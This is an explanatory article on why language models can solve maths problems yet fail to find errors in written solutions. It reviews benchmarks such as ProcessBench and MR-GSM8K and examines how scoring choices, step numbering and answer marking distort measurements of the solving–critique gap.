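# The Gap Between Solving Problems and Critiquing Solutions in Language Models

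## Solving a problem, finding an error and correcting it

A large language model can write a solution to a mathematics problem or judge whether somebody else's solution is correct. People who can do one can usually do the other, but a model may solve a problem and then approve a wrong solution to it. Sometimes a model also correctly judges a solution it could not have written. Researchers express this difference as the solving–critique gap, which is a model's solving accuracy minus its critique score on the same problems. The gap is negative when the model is better at critiquing than at solving.

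A small shopping problem is enough to show what the abilities are. Three pens cost $4. Ana buys 12 pens and pays with $20. How much change does she get? Twelve pens make 4 groups of three, 4 groups cost $16, and Ana gets $4 back. Here is a solution that goes wrong:

1. 12 / 3 = 4 groups of pens.
2. 4 × 4 = 18, so the pens cost $18.
3. 20 − 18 = 2, so the change is $2.

And here is one that goes wrong and still ends at the right change:

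1. Ana buys 12 pens and the price is $4.
2. 12 + 4 = 16, so the pens cost $16.
3. 20 − 16 = 4, so the change is $4.

Every sum in the second solution is correct, but step 2 adds a number of pens to a number of dollars. The result is meaningless and happens to be 16.

### Five tasks

A written solution that a model has to check, right or wrong, is a *candidate solution*, and the model that checks it is a *critic*, whether or not anyone trained it for the job. With the pen problem in hand, the tasks look like this:

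| Task | What the model must produce | Solution ending in $2 | Solution ending in $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | Its own answer, from the problem alone | $4 | $4 |
| Detection | Whether the candidate contains an error | It does | It does |
| Localization | The earliest step that goes wrong | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| Explanation | What is wrong with that step | 4 × 4 is 16, not 18 | Pens and dollars do not add |
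| Correction | A repaired solution | 4 × 4 = 16, change $4 | 12 / 3 = 4 groups, 4 × 4 = 16, change still $4 |

Detecting an error can mean detecting a wrong final answer or a mistake in the reasoning. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, therefore labelled the two separately. Many other researchers label only the final answer, because a program can check it easily, while judging the steps takes people. Under an answer-only label, the second pen solution counts as correct, and a critic that flags an error in it is marked wrong.

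Localization means finding the earliest wrong step, because later steps carry the error forward. In the first pen solution, 20 − 18 = 2 is correct subtraction but uses a wrong number, so markers could reasonably disagree about whether to call it an error. Tyen and colleagues therefore had their annotators stop at the first mistake. They collected 2,186 worked solutions to five tasks, including word sorting and multi-step arithmetic, and the human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 53% of cases. But when Tyen and colleagues gave a model the location of the error, its corrections raised accuracy on all five tasks, so finding the error seems to have been harder than correcting it.

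Explaining an error should be considered separately from finding it, because answers that are equally wrong can have very different causes. Someone who writes 4 × 4 = 18 has probably slipped, while someone who adds pens to dollars may not understand what a price per group is. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on detecting students' mistakes and on picking the misconception behind a mistake from a list of 55. Mistral-7B had the highest detection score on the data that mixed right and wrong student answers, but it never picked the correct misconception in more than about a quarter of cases. Qwen3.5-9B picked correctly in 55% of cases, with only a middling detection score. The evidence is thin, since there were only five models, the two tasks used different problem sets, and the detection scores were fairly close together, but it counts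 against treating finding a mistake and understanding it as one skill.

A model asked to correct a solution can reach the right answer by ignoring the solution and solving the problem afresh, and checking only the final answer cannot distinguish this from a repair. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert one error into each of 1,800 correct solutions, then tested eleven models on them. On the half taken from grade-school problems, GPT-4 reported an error in 93% of the solutions, identified the step containing it in 84% and chose the right type of error from nine options in 52%. It reached the correct answer in 88%, slightly more often than it found the wrong step, which is consistent with solving some of the problems afresh.

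The detection scores in these results can also be misleading, because all 1,800 solutions were wrong and a critic that reported an error in every one would have scored 100%. When Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, for the faulty step in the grade-school solutions, it reported an error in 91% of them and correctly identified the step in 18%. A test of critics needs to include error-free solutions as well as flawed ones. It also needs to measure the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong candidate solutions that the critic calls correct.

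### Four outcomes for one problem

Put solving and critique side by side for a single problem and there are four possible results.

We would expect a model that solves the pen problem to also reject the solution ending in $2, but we learn little from this about how it found the solution wrong. It may have read step 2 and objected to the 18, or it may have worked out $4 itself and noticed that $2 is different. The solution ending in $4 distinguishes the two methods, because a critic that only compares answers will accept it despite its error.

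If the model solves the problem but misjudges the candidate solution, it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. This could happen for several reasons. The model's reasoning may drift toward the candidate solution because the model has read it (*anchoring*). It may approve an invalid step because the final answer is right (*answer confirmation*). Or it may detect the error but misidentify where it occurs.

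When the model fails to solve the problem but still judges the candidate correctly, this suggests that recognizing good reasoning is easier than producing it. But the model can also judge correctly without recognizing good reasoning. A critic that approves everything will be right about every error-free solution, and a critic that wrongly believes the change is $5 will still be right to reject a wrong answer of $2.

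The remaining case, failure at both, suggests that the model lacks the mathematics, and it tells us nothing about critique in particular.

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, looked for the two mismatches in solutions where people had marked the earliest wrong step. In one problem, about how many good days a person had in a month, GPT-4 found the answer itself but placed the solution's first error at step 5. That step did contain a miscount, but the annotators had marked step 2, where the solution first misread the structure of the month. In another problem, to compute tan 315°, GPT-4 objected to the same sentence the annotators had marked, a false claim about the signs of sine and cosine in the fourth quadrant, but called it step 3 instead of step 2. The benchmark numbers its steps from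 zero, so this apparent failure may only mean that GPT-4 counted from one.

Their examples of the opposite mismatch are a sum of meditation and yoga hours over four weeks, and an algebra problem that gives a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42 and asks for 1/a + 1/b. GPT-4 solved both incorrectly but then correctly approved the written solutions. Both solutions were error-free, however, so a critic that could not tell right from wrong might also have approved them. The more telling case is a model that cannot solve a problem but still identifies the first wrong step in someone else's attempt.

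### Two opposed expectations

Before looking at data, one could argue for a gap in either direction.

The argument that checking should be easier is old, and in this field it appears at the very start. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, took it as a general fact that verification is the simpler task and built a method on it: one model wrote 100 solutions to a problem, a second model scored them, and the top-scoring solution became the answer. The gain was about what they would have expected from a model 30 times larger. (They trained the scorer on final answers alone, and noted that some flawed reasoning therefore passed as correct. The second pen solution would have been a training example of good work.)

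*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three versions of the argument that other writers tend to conflate. The first contrasts recall with recognition of facts, since picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. The second concerns computation and underlies the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check but may have taken an evening to fill in. Most people's intuition is that finding a solution is harder than checking one, but no proof has been published, and as late as 28 November 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported only rumours of AI breakthroughs. The third version is aesthetic, as when a reader recognizes great prose without being able to write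 it.

Davidson and colleagues also tested factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. The models could confirm a fact and reject a false version of it before they could produce it on request. With more training, seven of the eight closed or nearly closed this gap, but it persisted throughout training in the smallest Phi-4 model.

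It is unclear how much of this carries over to the pen problem. A completed sudoku can be checked quickly, but to check that $4 is the right change, the critic has to do much the same arithmetic as the solver. A candidate solution does give the critic a plan (divide, multiply, subtract), which is often the difficult part of a word problem. This saves work when the plan is sound, but in the second pen solution the mistake is in the plan itself.

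*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) gives a reason to expect the opposite. It argues that training a model to reproduce expert-like text teaches it to generate such text without teaching it to understand the text equally well. People seldom write an expert answer they do not understand, but a model might, because its training rewards understanding only to the extent that it helps the model reproduce the text. West and colleagues hypothesize that if a person and a model are equally good at generating on some task, the person should be clearly better at understanding.

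West and colleagues tested models' understanding in two ways, by asking them to choose the right response from a set of candidates and by asking them questions about text they had just written. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at producing responses but worse at choosing them. Accuracy at choosing depended on how difficult the wrong options were. In one summarization task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The paper makes a gap between solving and critiquing plausible, but it doesn't measure the one at issue here, because none of the datasets was mathematical and a model that is worse than people at choosing may still choose better than it generates.

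*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) came closer, though with trivia questions. Three models answered 905 questions and then graded other models' answers. GPT-4 was correct 88% of the time when answering and 80% when grading. GPT-3.5 scored 79% at answering and 62% at grading, while PaLM-2, the weakest at answering, scored 66% and 70%. Even on questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4 rejected 356 right answers from other models and accepted 118 wrong ones.

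Oh and colleagues also found the reverse mismatch, in which a model recognizes correct answers it could not produce. PaLM-2 approved 296 of the 332 correct answers to questions it had got wrong, but this is weak evidence of recognition because it also approved 262 of 313 wrong answers to questions it had got right, a false acceptance rate of 84%. GPT-4 gives far better evidence, though from a small sample. It approved 35 of the 45 correct answers it could not produce, with a false acceptance rate of about 20%.

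### Problem sets, reasoning-trained models and probes

Two problem sets supply most of the material for later studies. GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, like the pen problem, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, with answers in a fixed format so that a program can mark them. In 2021 the best models solved between 3% and 7% of MATH, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 out of 20 problems right.

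Those scores are out of date. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave nine recent models a selection of problems drawn mainly from the two sets, and all nine solved about 95% or more. These were *reasoning-trained models*, which developers train to write a long *chain of thought*, or step-by-step text, before the answer. The training is mostly reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. It gives the argument from the generative AI paradox a new form, because it rewards reaching the right answer, not examining anyone's steps. Sun and colleagues favour that explanation for the critique failures they found, but acknowledge that they did not test the training itself.

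Some of the later evidence comes from inside the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each position in the text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from these vectors. For instance, researchers might record the hidden state at the last word of many candidate solutions, train a probe to distinguish valid reasoning from invalid, and test it on solutions left out of its training. They often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

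A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states. In *activation patching*, they replace hidden states in one run with those from another. For example, they might give a critic that is reading "the change is $4" the states it would have had for "$5", and see whether its verdict changes. In *steering*, they add a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model writes, and see whether its behaviour changes.

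## How the gap is measured and what distorts the measurement

To measure the gap between solving and critiquing, researchers need solutions in which people have already found the first error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 of them. Twelve open-weight models wrote the solutions, 400 to problems from GSM8K, 1,000 to problems from MATH and 2,000 to problems from two Olympiad-level sets. A critic reads the problem and the solution and returns the position of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if it finds no error. In one item, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The third step of the solution relies on cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so the critic should return 2.

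Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the errors. Three of them read each solution alongside a reference solution, which critics don't get. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, so those left are the clearer cases. People also find it difficult to locate the first error. The first three experts all agreed on only 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions, compared with 96% of the error-free ones.

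The scoring needs two rates. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the right step, and *b* the share of error-free solutions to which it answers −1. Then:

critique F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) still uses the same index and F1. The solving–critique gap is solving accuracy minus a critique score, but that score could be F1, raw accuracy over all items, or *a* alone. The choice can change the gap by tens of points.

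Raw accuracy is the most misleading of these. A critic that answers −1 to everything is right on 48.3% of the GSM8K solutions, because 193 of the 400 are error-free. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, the same critic's accuracy drops to 24.1%, because only 241 of the 1,000 solutions are error-free. Its F1 is zero on both sets because *a* is zero.

Papers compute F1 differently, so their scores shouldn't be compared without checking the formulas. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, also tested critics on ProcessBench, but they computed F1 from precision and recall on the error-free solutions. Precision is the share of the critic's acceptances that are right, and recall is the share of error-free solutions it accepts. On GSM8K, the critic that always answers −1 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 48.3%, so its F1 is 65.

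Even on the stricter F1, critics with different faults can get similar scores. In Zheng and colleagues' results for GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3-8B both scored poorly, at 14.3 and 13.1. The Qwen model seems to approve nearly everything, since it accepted every error-free solution and located only 7.7% of the errors. The Llama model located 42.5% of the errors, but it objects to nearly everything and accepted only 7.8% of the error-free solutions.

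### A critic that does worse than always accepting

In March 2026, Zhang, Fu and Jin gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the GSM8K and MATH parts of ProcessBench twice, once to solve the problems and once to critique the solutions. GPT-4 solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems. When critiquing, it accepted 91.2% of the error-free solutions but correctly located the error in only 4.7% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 8.9. The gap between its solving and critiquing scores is 86 points if critiquing is measured by F1, but 48.5 points if it is measured by raw accuracy, which was 46.4%.

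Taken at face value, GPT-4's raw accuracy is lower than the 48.3% that a critic would get by ignoring the solutions and always answering −1. The three reported rates imply that about 48% of the items were error-free, which agrees with ProcessBench's own count. The table compares GPT-4 with the critics from Zheng and colleagues' tests. All figures are percentages on GSM8K, and the raw accuracies are calculated from the numbers of flawed and error-free solutions.

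| Critic | Right step named in flawed solutions | Error-free solutions accepted | Raw accuracy | Critique F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers −1 | 0 | 100 | 48.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 4.7 | 91.2 | 46.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.7 | 100 | 52.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 | 7.8 | 25.8 | 13.1 |

GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-4, so we'd expect it to do better, but it is odd that the two accepted exactly the same share of error-free solutions while differing by 65 points on flawed ones. GPT-4's 4.7% is also hard to believe because, in Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 picked out the faulty step in 84% of the grade-school solutions. The errors in that experiment were artificial and perhaps easier to spot, but that is a very large difference to attribute to the choice of errors.

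A mismatch in numbering would produce this pattern. If GPT-4 counted steps from one instead of zero, as it may have done on the tan 315° problem (item math-509), then whenever it found the right step, its answer was one too high and the program marked it wrong. The score on error-free solutions would be unaffected, because −1 means "no error" wherever the count starts.

Numbering can't explain every miss, though. On the problem about good days in a month, subtracting one from GPT-4's answer still leaves it two steps late, so this miss looks like a real failure to find the first error.

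GPT-4 may instead have answered −1 to nearly everything, much as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B seems to have done. Either way, its score of under 5% is too low for random guessing, so its errors must have been systematic. Flawed GSM8K solutions have 5.3 steps on average, so a critic that picked at random among the steps and −1 would be right about one time in six.

GPT-4's individual answers on the flawed solutions would show which explanation is right. If most are −1, it approved bad work. If most are one more than the label, the numbering is at fault, since critics don't often miss by just one step. Wu and colleagues scored the same verdicts both strictly and with a tolerance of one step either way. Their GSM8K figures for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning-trained model, work out to 180 of the 207 errors placed exactly and 194 placed within one step, a difference of only 14.

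Until someone does that count, both the mismatch and the gap of 86 points are unconfirmed. The mistake would be easy to prevent. Zheng and colleagues tag each paragraph of the solution with its number, starting from 0, so that the critic can copy the number instead of counting. The prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a later test of the same kind with harder mathematics, specifies counting from 0 and gives example answers for cases where step 0 or step 3 is the first wrong one.

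### Do models critique better what they can solve?

Zhang, Fu and Jin's main positive result is that both models, on both problem sets, critiqued more accurately on the items they had solved. They conclude that expertise in solving supports critique, but grant that an item's difficulty could affect both scores. A further problem is that the comparison pools flawed and error-free solutions.

ProcessBench has equal numbers of right and wrong final answers in each set, but not for each problem. Models get most easy problems right, so easy problems probably supply a disproportionate share of the error-free solutions. A critic that tends to accept solutions will then look better on easy problems, which are also the ones it can solve, whether or not being able to solve a problem helps it judge the solutions.

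We can see how large this effect might be from GPT-4's own rates. It failed to solve about 20 of the 400 GSM8K problems. Suppose that 190 of the 380 solved problems came with an error-free solution, but only 3 of the 20 unsolved ones did. This split is invented, but the total of 193 error-free solutions is real. Now suppose GPT-4 is equally good at critiquing in both groups, judging 91.2% of error-free solutions and 4.7% of flawed ones correctly. Its critique accuracy would be 48% on the solved problems and 18% on the unsolved ones, a 30-point difference, even though we assumed that solving a problem doesn't make GPT-4 better at critiquing solutions to it.

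In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well critics judged right and wrong solutions separately. They had 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o write and judge solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, as well as to problems in other subjects. They labelled solutions right or wrong by final answer only, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. As problems got easier, critics accepted more of the right solutions but showed no clear trend in how many wrong ones they rejected. So the link that Zhang, Fu and Jin found may well be real for error-free solutions, but it has much less support for catching errors, which is what most people want a critic for.

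Comparing models gives a different result from comparing items. Among Zhou and colleagues' models, better solvers were generally better critics, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of the critics' accuracies on right and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65% (guessing would give 50%), no matter how well they could solve problems. So it's quite possible for a better solver to be a better critic even though a given critic is no better at finding errors in solutions to problems it finds easy.

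A proper test of the item-level claim would use only the flawed solutions and compare the model's critique scores on problems it solved with its scores on problems it didn't. This would hardly be worth doing for GPT-4 on GSM8K, because it left only about 20 problems unsolved and its critique scores would also be unreliable if the numbering is off.

### Why does GPT-5 solve only 30.5% of MATH?

On MATH, the solving scores that Zhang, Fu and Jin report look far too low: 29.8% for GPT-4 and 30.5% for GPT-5. On a 500-problem selection from MATH, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard and 99.4% on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, the latter with its reasoning set to high. OpenAI's *simple-evals* (2024), a public collection of tests and results, lists scores between 64% and 73% for three versions of GPT-4 Turbo, a later relative of GPT-4.

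Problem difficulty can't explain a fall from 96% to 30.5%, though the MATH problems in ProcessBench may be harder than average because half of the solutions had to end in a wrong answer. The other half ended in the right answer, and experts found 406 of them free of errors. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote 247 of those 406. If the 30.5% is correct, GPT-5 solved about 305 of 1,000 items, while much weaker models had reached the right answer on 500 of them.

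The most likely cause is that the marking rejects correct answers. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, but MATH answers can be fractions, roots, intervals or coordinates, and there are often several correct ways to write them, such as 1/2, 0.5 or the typesetting code for a fraction. A program that only compares strings of characters will reject many right answers. Vals AI found that the way a program extracts and compares answers matters on MATH, and switched to newer code because it was much more reliable than the original. Marking errors could also explain why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored less than one point apart. The two models are unlikely to be equally good at competition mathematics, but the marking could easily have capped their scores at about the same level.

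A less likely but more serious error is that the scoring program may have compared GPT-5's answers with those in the candidate solutions instead of the reference answers. The sample record that Zheng and colleagues print contains the problem, the solution and a note of whether its final answer is right, but no reference answer, so anyone testing solving has to get the answers from the original MATH set. With this error, a perfect solver would score about 50%, and "solved" would mean little more than "the candidate was right". The model would then seem to critique best on the problems it had solved simply because those had correct candidate solutions. This can't have happened on GSM8K, where GPT-4 scored 94.9%, and there is no direct evidence that it happened on MATH.

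Both explanations are guesses that the models' written answers would confirm or rule out. But a fault in the solving score is much more plausible than GPT-5 failing two-thirds of MATH. If its true accuracy on these items is near 96%, the gap on MATH is about 65 points larger than the reported figures imply. The comparison of solved with unsolved items is also less reliable, because many items may be counted as unsolved only because their answers are awkward to write.

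### Controls for a fair comparison

The solving and critique scores should come from the same problems, as Zhang, Fu and Jin's do. Ideally, each problem should also have both right and wrong solutions, so that the effects of difficulty and correctness can be separated. Zhou and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from each model, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each.

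A model's measured gap can also vary widely depending on which model wrote the candidate solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones follow a mistake through consistently to the end. ProcessBench's solutions all come from models not trained for long reasoning. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason most recent reasoning models score above 90% on it when they only have to detect an error.

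Answer formats are harder to match. A solver has almost no chance of guessing the right number or formula, but a critic that only says "right" or "wrong" can score 50% on a balanced set by guessing, so a model with no ability at either task would appear to be 50 points better at critique. Localization is closer to solving in this respect, though guessing still helps a little. Researchers can easily match how they collect and read the answers. Zheng and colleagues have critics put the index in a box at the end, as models commonly do with answers to mathematics problems. Some outputs will still contain no readable verdict, and the rule for these should be the same for both tasks. Zhou and colleagues count such a critique as half right, which is reasonable for a yes-or-no verdict but would give a solution far too much credit.

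The model should also get the same amount of reasoning for both tasks, in length and in number of attempts. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning-trained model, had a critique F1 of 88.0 on GSM8K when Zheng and colleagues took the majority vote of eight critiques, but 70.9 with a single critique generated by always choosing the most likely next word. Comparing majority-voted solutions with single critiques could therefore create a gap of that size even if the model were equally good at both tasks. In their main results, Zheng and colleagues used a majority vote of eight attempts for the open-weight models but one attempt for GPT-4o, so that comparison isn't quite even either.

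Finally, flawed and error-free solutions need separate scores, and flawed ones need two, one for rejecting the solution and one for locating the error. ProcessBench counts both naming the wrong step and approving the whole solution as misses, but only approval could lead someone relying on the critic to accept a flawed solution. On the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions, gpt-oss-120b failed to name the exact step 27 times, but it still rejected the solution in 23 of those cases, so its false acceptance rate was about 2%.

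## Evidence that models miss errors in problems they can solve

A critic can accept a flawed solution, report an error where there is none, or detect a real error but place it in the wrong step. Few of the studies that tested for these failures also had the critic solve the same problems. Much of the evidence therefore shows that models are weak critics, but it only indirectly supports the claim that they are worse at critiquing than at solving.

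### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Some of GPT-4's apparent inability to find mistakes came from the way researchers prompted it. On BIG-Bench Mistake, a test that Tyen and colleagues published in November 2023, GPT-4 did best of three prompts with the one that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each step in turn, scoring 53%. It scored 43% when it wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and 40% when it read a whole solution and named a step. The differences were much larger on single tasks. With written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 91% on puzzles about tracking objects that people swap, but its score on logical deduction fell from 68% to 10%. It apparently approved nearly everything in the logical deduction task, although 294 of the 300 solutions contained a mistake.

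These results also can't establish a gap between solving and critiquing, because the experiment measured only critiquing. Tyen and colleagues chose the five tasks partly because PaLM 2, which wrote the solutions, did badly on them, so we can't assume the critics could solve them.

The other half of the paper's title, that models can correct errors given their location, also needs qualification, because more than half of PaLM 2's wrong answers on each task stayed wrong even with the location supplied. Without telling PaLM 2 what was wrong, a program deleted the faulty step, had the model write new versions until one differed from the original, and let it continue from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made up to 11% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%, so using the location roughly doubled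 the repairs on most tasks.

A month later, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, scored the three failures separately. They had a small mathematics model write 2,999 solutions to GSM8K problems and variants of them. People then marked whether each solution was correct and, if not, its first wrong step and the reason for the error. The table shows failure rates, in percent, calculated from their results for five critics that were given no worked examples. The last column covers cases where the critic rejected a flawed solution but didn't name the right step.

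| Critic | Flawed solutions accepted | Error-free solutions flagged | Flawed solutions rejected, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 17 | 32 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 13 | 40 | 60 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 84 | 63 |

False acceptance was the rarest failure for all five models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest rate, but only because it objected to almost everything. GPT-4 Turbo could mostly tell flawed solutions from error-free ones, but its main weakness was locating the error. It identified the step containing the error in 49% of flawed solutions, and nearly always gave the right reason when it did (46% of flawed solutions).

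DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet came close to GPT-4 at solving GSM8K problems but trailed GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20 points on a score that combines all three tasks. This suggests that models that solve problems about equally well can differ a lot in how well they critique solutions. However, more than half of the test's problems are altered to ask for code, or to give the answer and hide one of the inputs. Scores on ordinary GSM8K may therefore overstate how well these models could solve the altered problems.

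Some of the worst results probably have little to do with critique. MetaMath-70B, a model trained for mathematics, accepted 8% of the error-free solutions and rejected 0.3% of the flawed ones, so it must usually have given no usable verdict. Worked examples could also change how a critic failed. Without examples, Claude 3 Haiku caught 52% of the flawed solutions. After reading three graded solutions as examples, two of them correct, it accepted 99% of the error-free solutions and caught only 8% of the flawed ones. Zeng and colleagues then varied the number of correct examples and found that the critics' verdicts followed it closely.

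In the most direct comparison from this period, *DOP*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models the same 2,861 grade-school problems twice, once to solve and once with a wrong solution to correct. They counted a correction as successful if it ended in the right answer. GPT-4 solved 2,458 of the problems but failed to correct the wrong solution to 306 of them (12%). GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 59% of the problems it had solved, and MetaMath-7B on 79%.

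Some mismatches would arise even if a model just solved every problem twice, because its second answer might differ from its first. But these chance mismatches should be about equally common in both directions. GPT-4 corrected 165 solutions to problems it hadn't solved. Subtracting these from its failures to correct solutions to problems it had solved leaves 141 failures, or 5% of all the problems. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same subtraction leaves 21%. These are more believable estimates of the gap than the raw failure rates. It is surprising that a gap remains, because a model could have passed the correction test just by solving each problem again.

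In one problem that GPT-4 solved but critiqued incorrectly, Francine drives 140 km on each day she goes to work and stays home three days a week. The question is how far she drives in four weeks. She works four days a week, so the answer is 2,240 km. The wrong solution assumed that she works five days a week, which gave 2,800 km, and then subtracted 12 days at home to get 1,120 km. GPT-4 noticed an error but blamed the subtraction, saying that the 2,800 km already accounted for the days at home. It kept the false assumption of five workdays and gave 2,800 km as the answer.

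### Did o1 solve well but detect badly?

In *Exposing the Achilles' Heel*, Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025) concluded that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning-trained model, reached about 90% on reasoning and final answers in complex tasks but remained weak at detecting mistakes. They gave models a problem with a solution and asked them to judge the solution, correct it if necessary, and give a final answer. Some of the flawed solutions came from small models. The researchers made the others by applying six rules to correct solutions, such as swapping two numbers, changing an operation or deleting a step.

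Their best evidence is from JEEBench, a set of difficult problems. On the rule-altered solutions and their correct originals, o1 gave the right final answer 86% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, but the two were almost equally good at detecting errors, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.79. On GSM8K, both models got nearly every final answer right, but o1 was worse than GPT-4o at detecting errors, with an F1 of 0.70 against 0.85.

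The 90% figure holds on only some of the problem sets. Given the same kind of candidate solutions, o1 was right on 96% of GSM8K and 91% of MATH, but on 45% of MathBench, where GPT-4o reached 87%. The format of the answers may explain o1's low score, as it may explain GPT-5's on MATH. The models gave all these answers after reading a candidate solution, so the scores don't measure how well they solve a problem without one.

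A bigger problem with the detection scores is that two of the six rules only shuffle or delete steps. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these changes introduce no explicit reasoning error, yet the resulting solutions count as flawed. If F1 treats flawed solutions as the class to detect, a critic could catch every error from the other four rules, make no mistakes on correct solutions, and still score 0.80 because it accepted all the shuffled and shortened ones. That equals o1's best result on the rule-altered sets. At least part of o1's weakness may come from differing standards for whether a missing step is a mistake.

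On the small models' errors, o1's F1 ranged from 0.84 on GSM8K to 0.99 on JEEBench, about level with GPT-4o. That part of the test had no error-free solutions, so the high scores are little evidence that o1 can tell wrong solutions from correct ones. The study suggests that o1 was no better a critic than GPT-4o, but it is much weaker evidence that o1 was a bad critic.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected long solutions with expert annotations in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. On some of the tasks, experts still critiqued solutions better than the best models of the time.

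### The logic tasks, two years later

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested reasoning-trained models on BIG-Bench Mistake in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026). They reported a very large improvement over GPT-4, but their GPT-4 scores match those from the whole-solution prompt, which was often not GPT-4's best prompt. The table therefore also gives GPT-4's best score from any of Tyen and colleagues' three prompts. All figures are percentages of solutions for which the critic gave the right location.

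| Task | GPT-4, as compared in 2026 | GPT-4, best prompt | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35 | 44 | 51 | 64 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Logical deduction | 41 | 68 | 78 | 83 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44 | 44 | 91 | 91 |
| Closing brackets in order | 17 | 44 | 74 | 89 |

Performance on tracking objects barely improved, because GPT-4 could already do the task when it wrote out its reasoning. Performance improved greatly on arithmetic and brackets, and moderately on logical deduction. Results from two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model also suggest that how much training for long reasoning helps depends on the task. The version with this training correctly located 51% of the word-sorting errors, compared with 3% for the version without it, but the two were within a percentage point of each other on tracking objects and arithmetic.

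o3 still fails on more than a third of the word-sorting solutions, even though it can easily put words in alphabetical order. One of Tyen and colleagues' examples suggests a reason. The solution sorts four words, but its fourth step lists only three, leaving out "hypochlorite". The final step puts the word back and gives the right order. Annotators marked the fourth step as the first mistake, but a critic could easily regard the omission as harmless, or not notice it because the final order is correct. Finding such an error requires checking each step against a strict standard, which is a different skill from sorting.

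### Work by real students

Most candidate solutions in these tests came from models. When people write them, critics do noticeably worse.

In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven vision models from 2025 with questions about 2,030 images of students' handwritten and hand-drawn answers to school mathematics problems. The questions, many of them written by teachers, ranged from how many triangles a student drew to what the student got wrong. All eleven models answered less accurately when the student's work contained an error. Among student answers to the same problem, the difference was between 6 and 10 percentage points. The difference remained after one of the researchers redrew 336 of the images neatly, so untidy handwriting wasn't the explanation.

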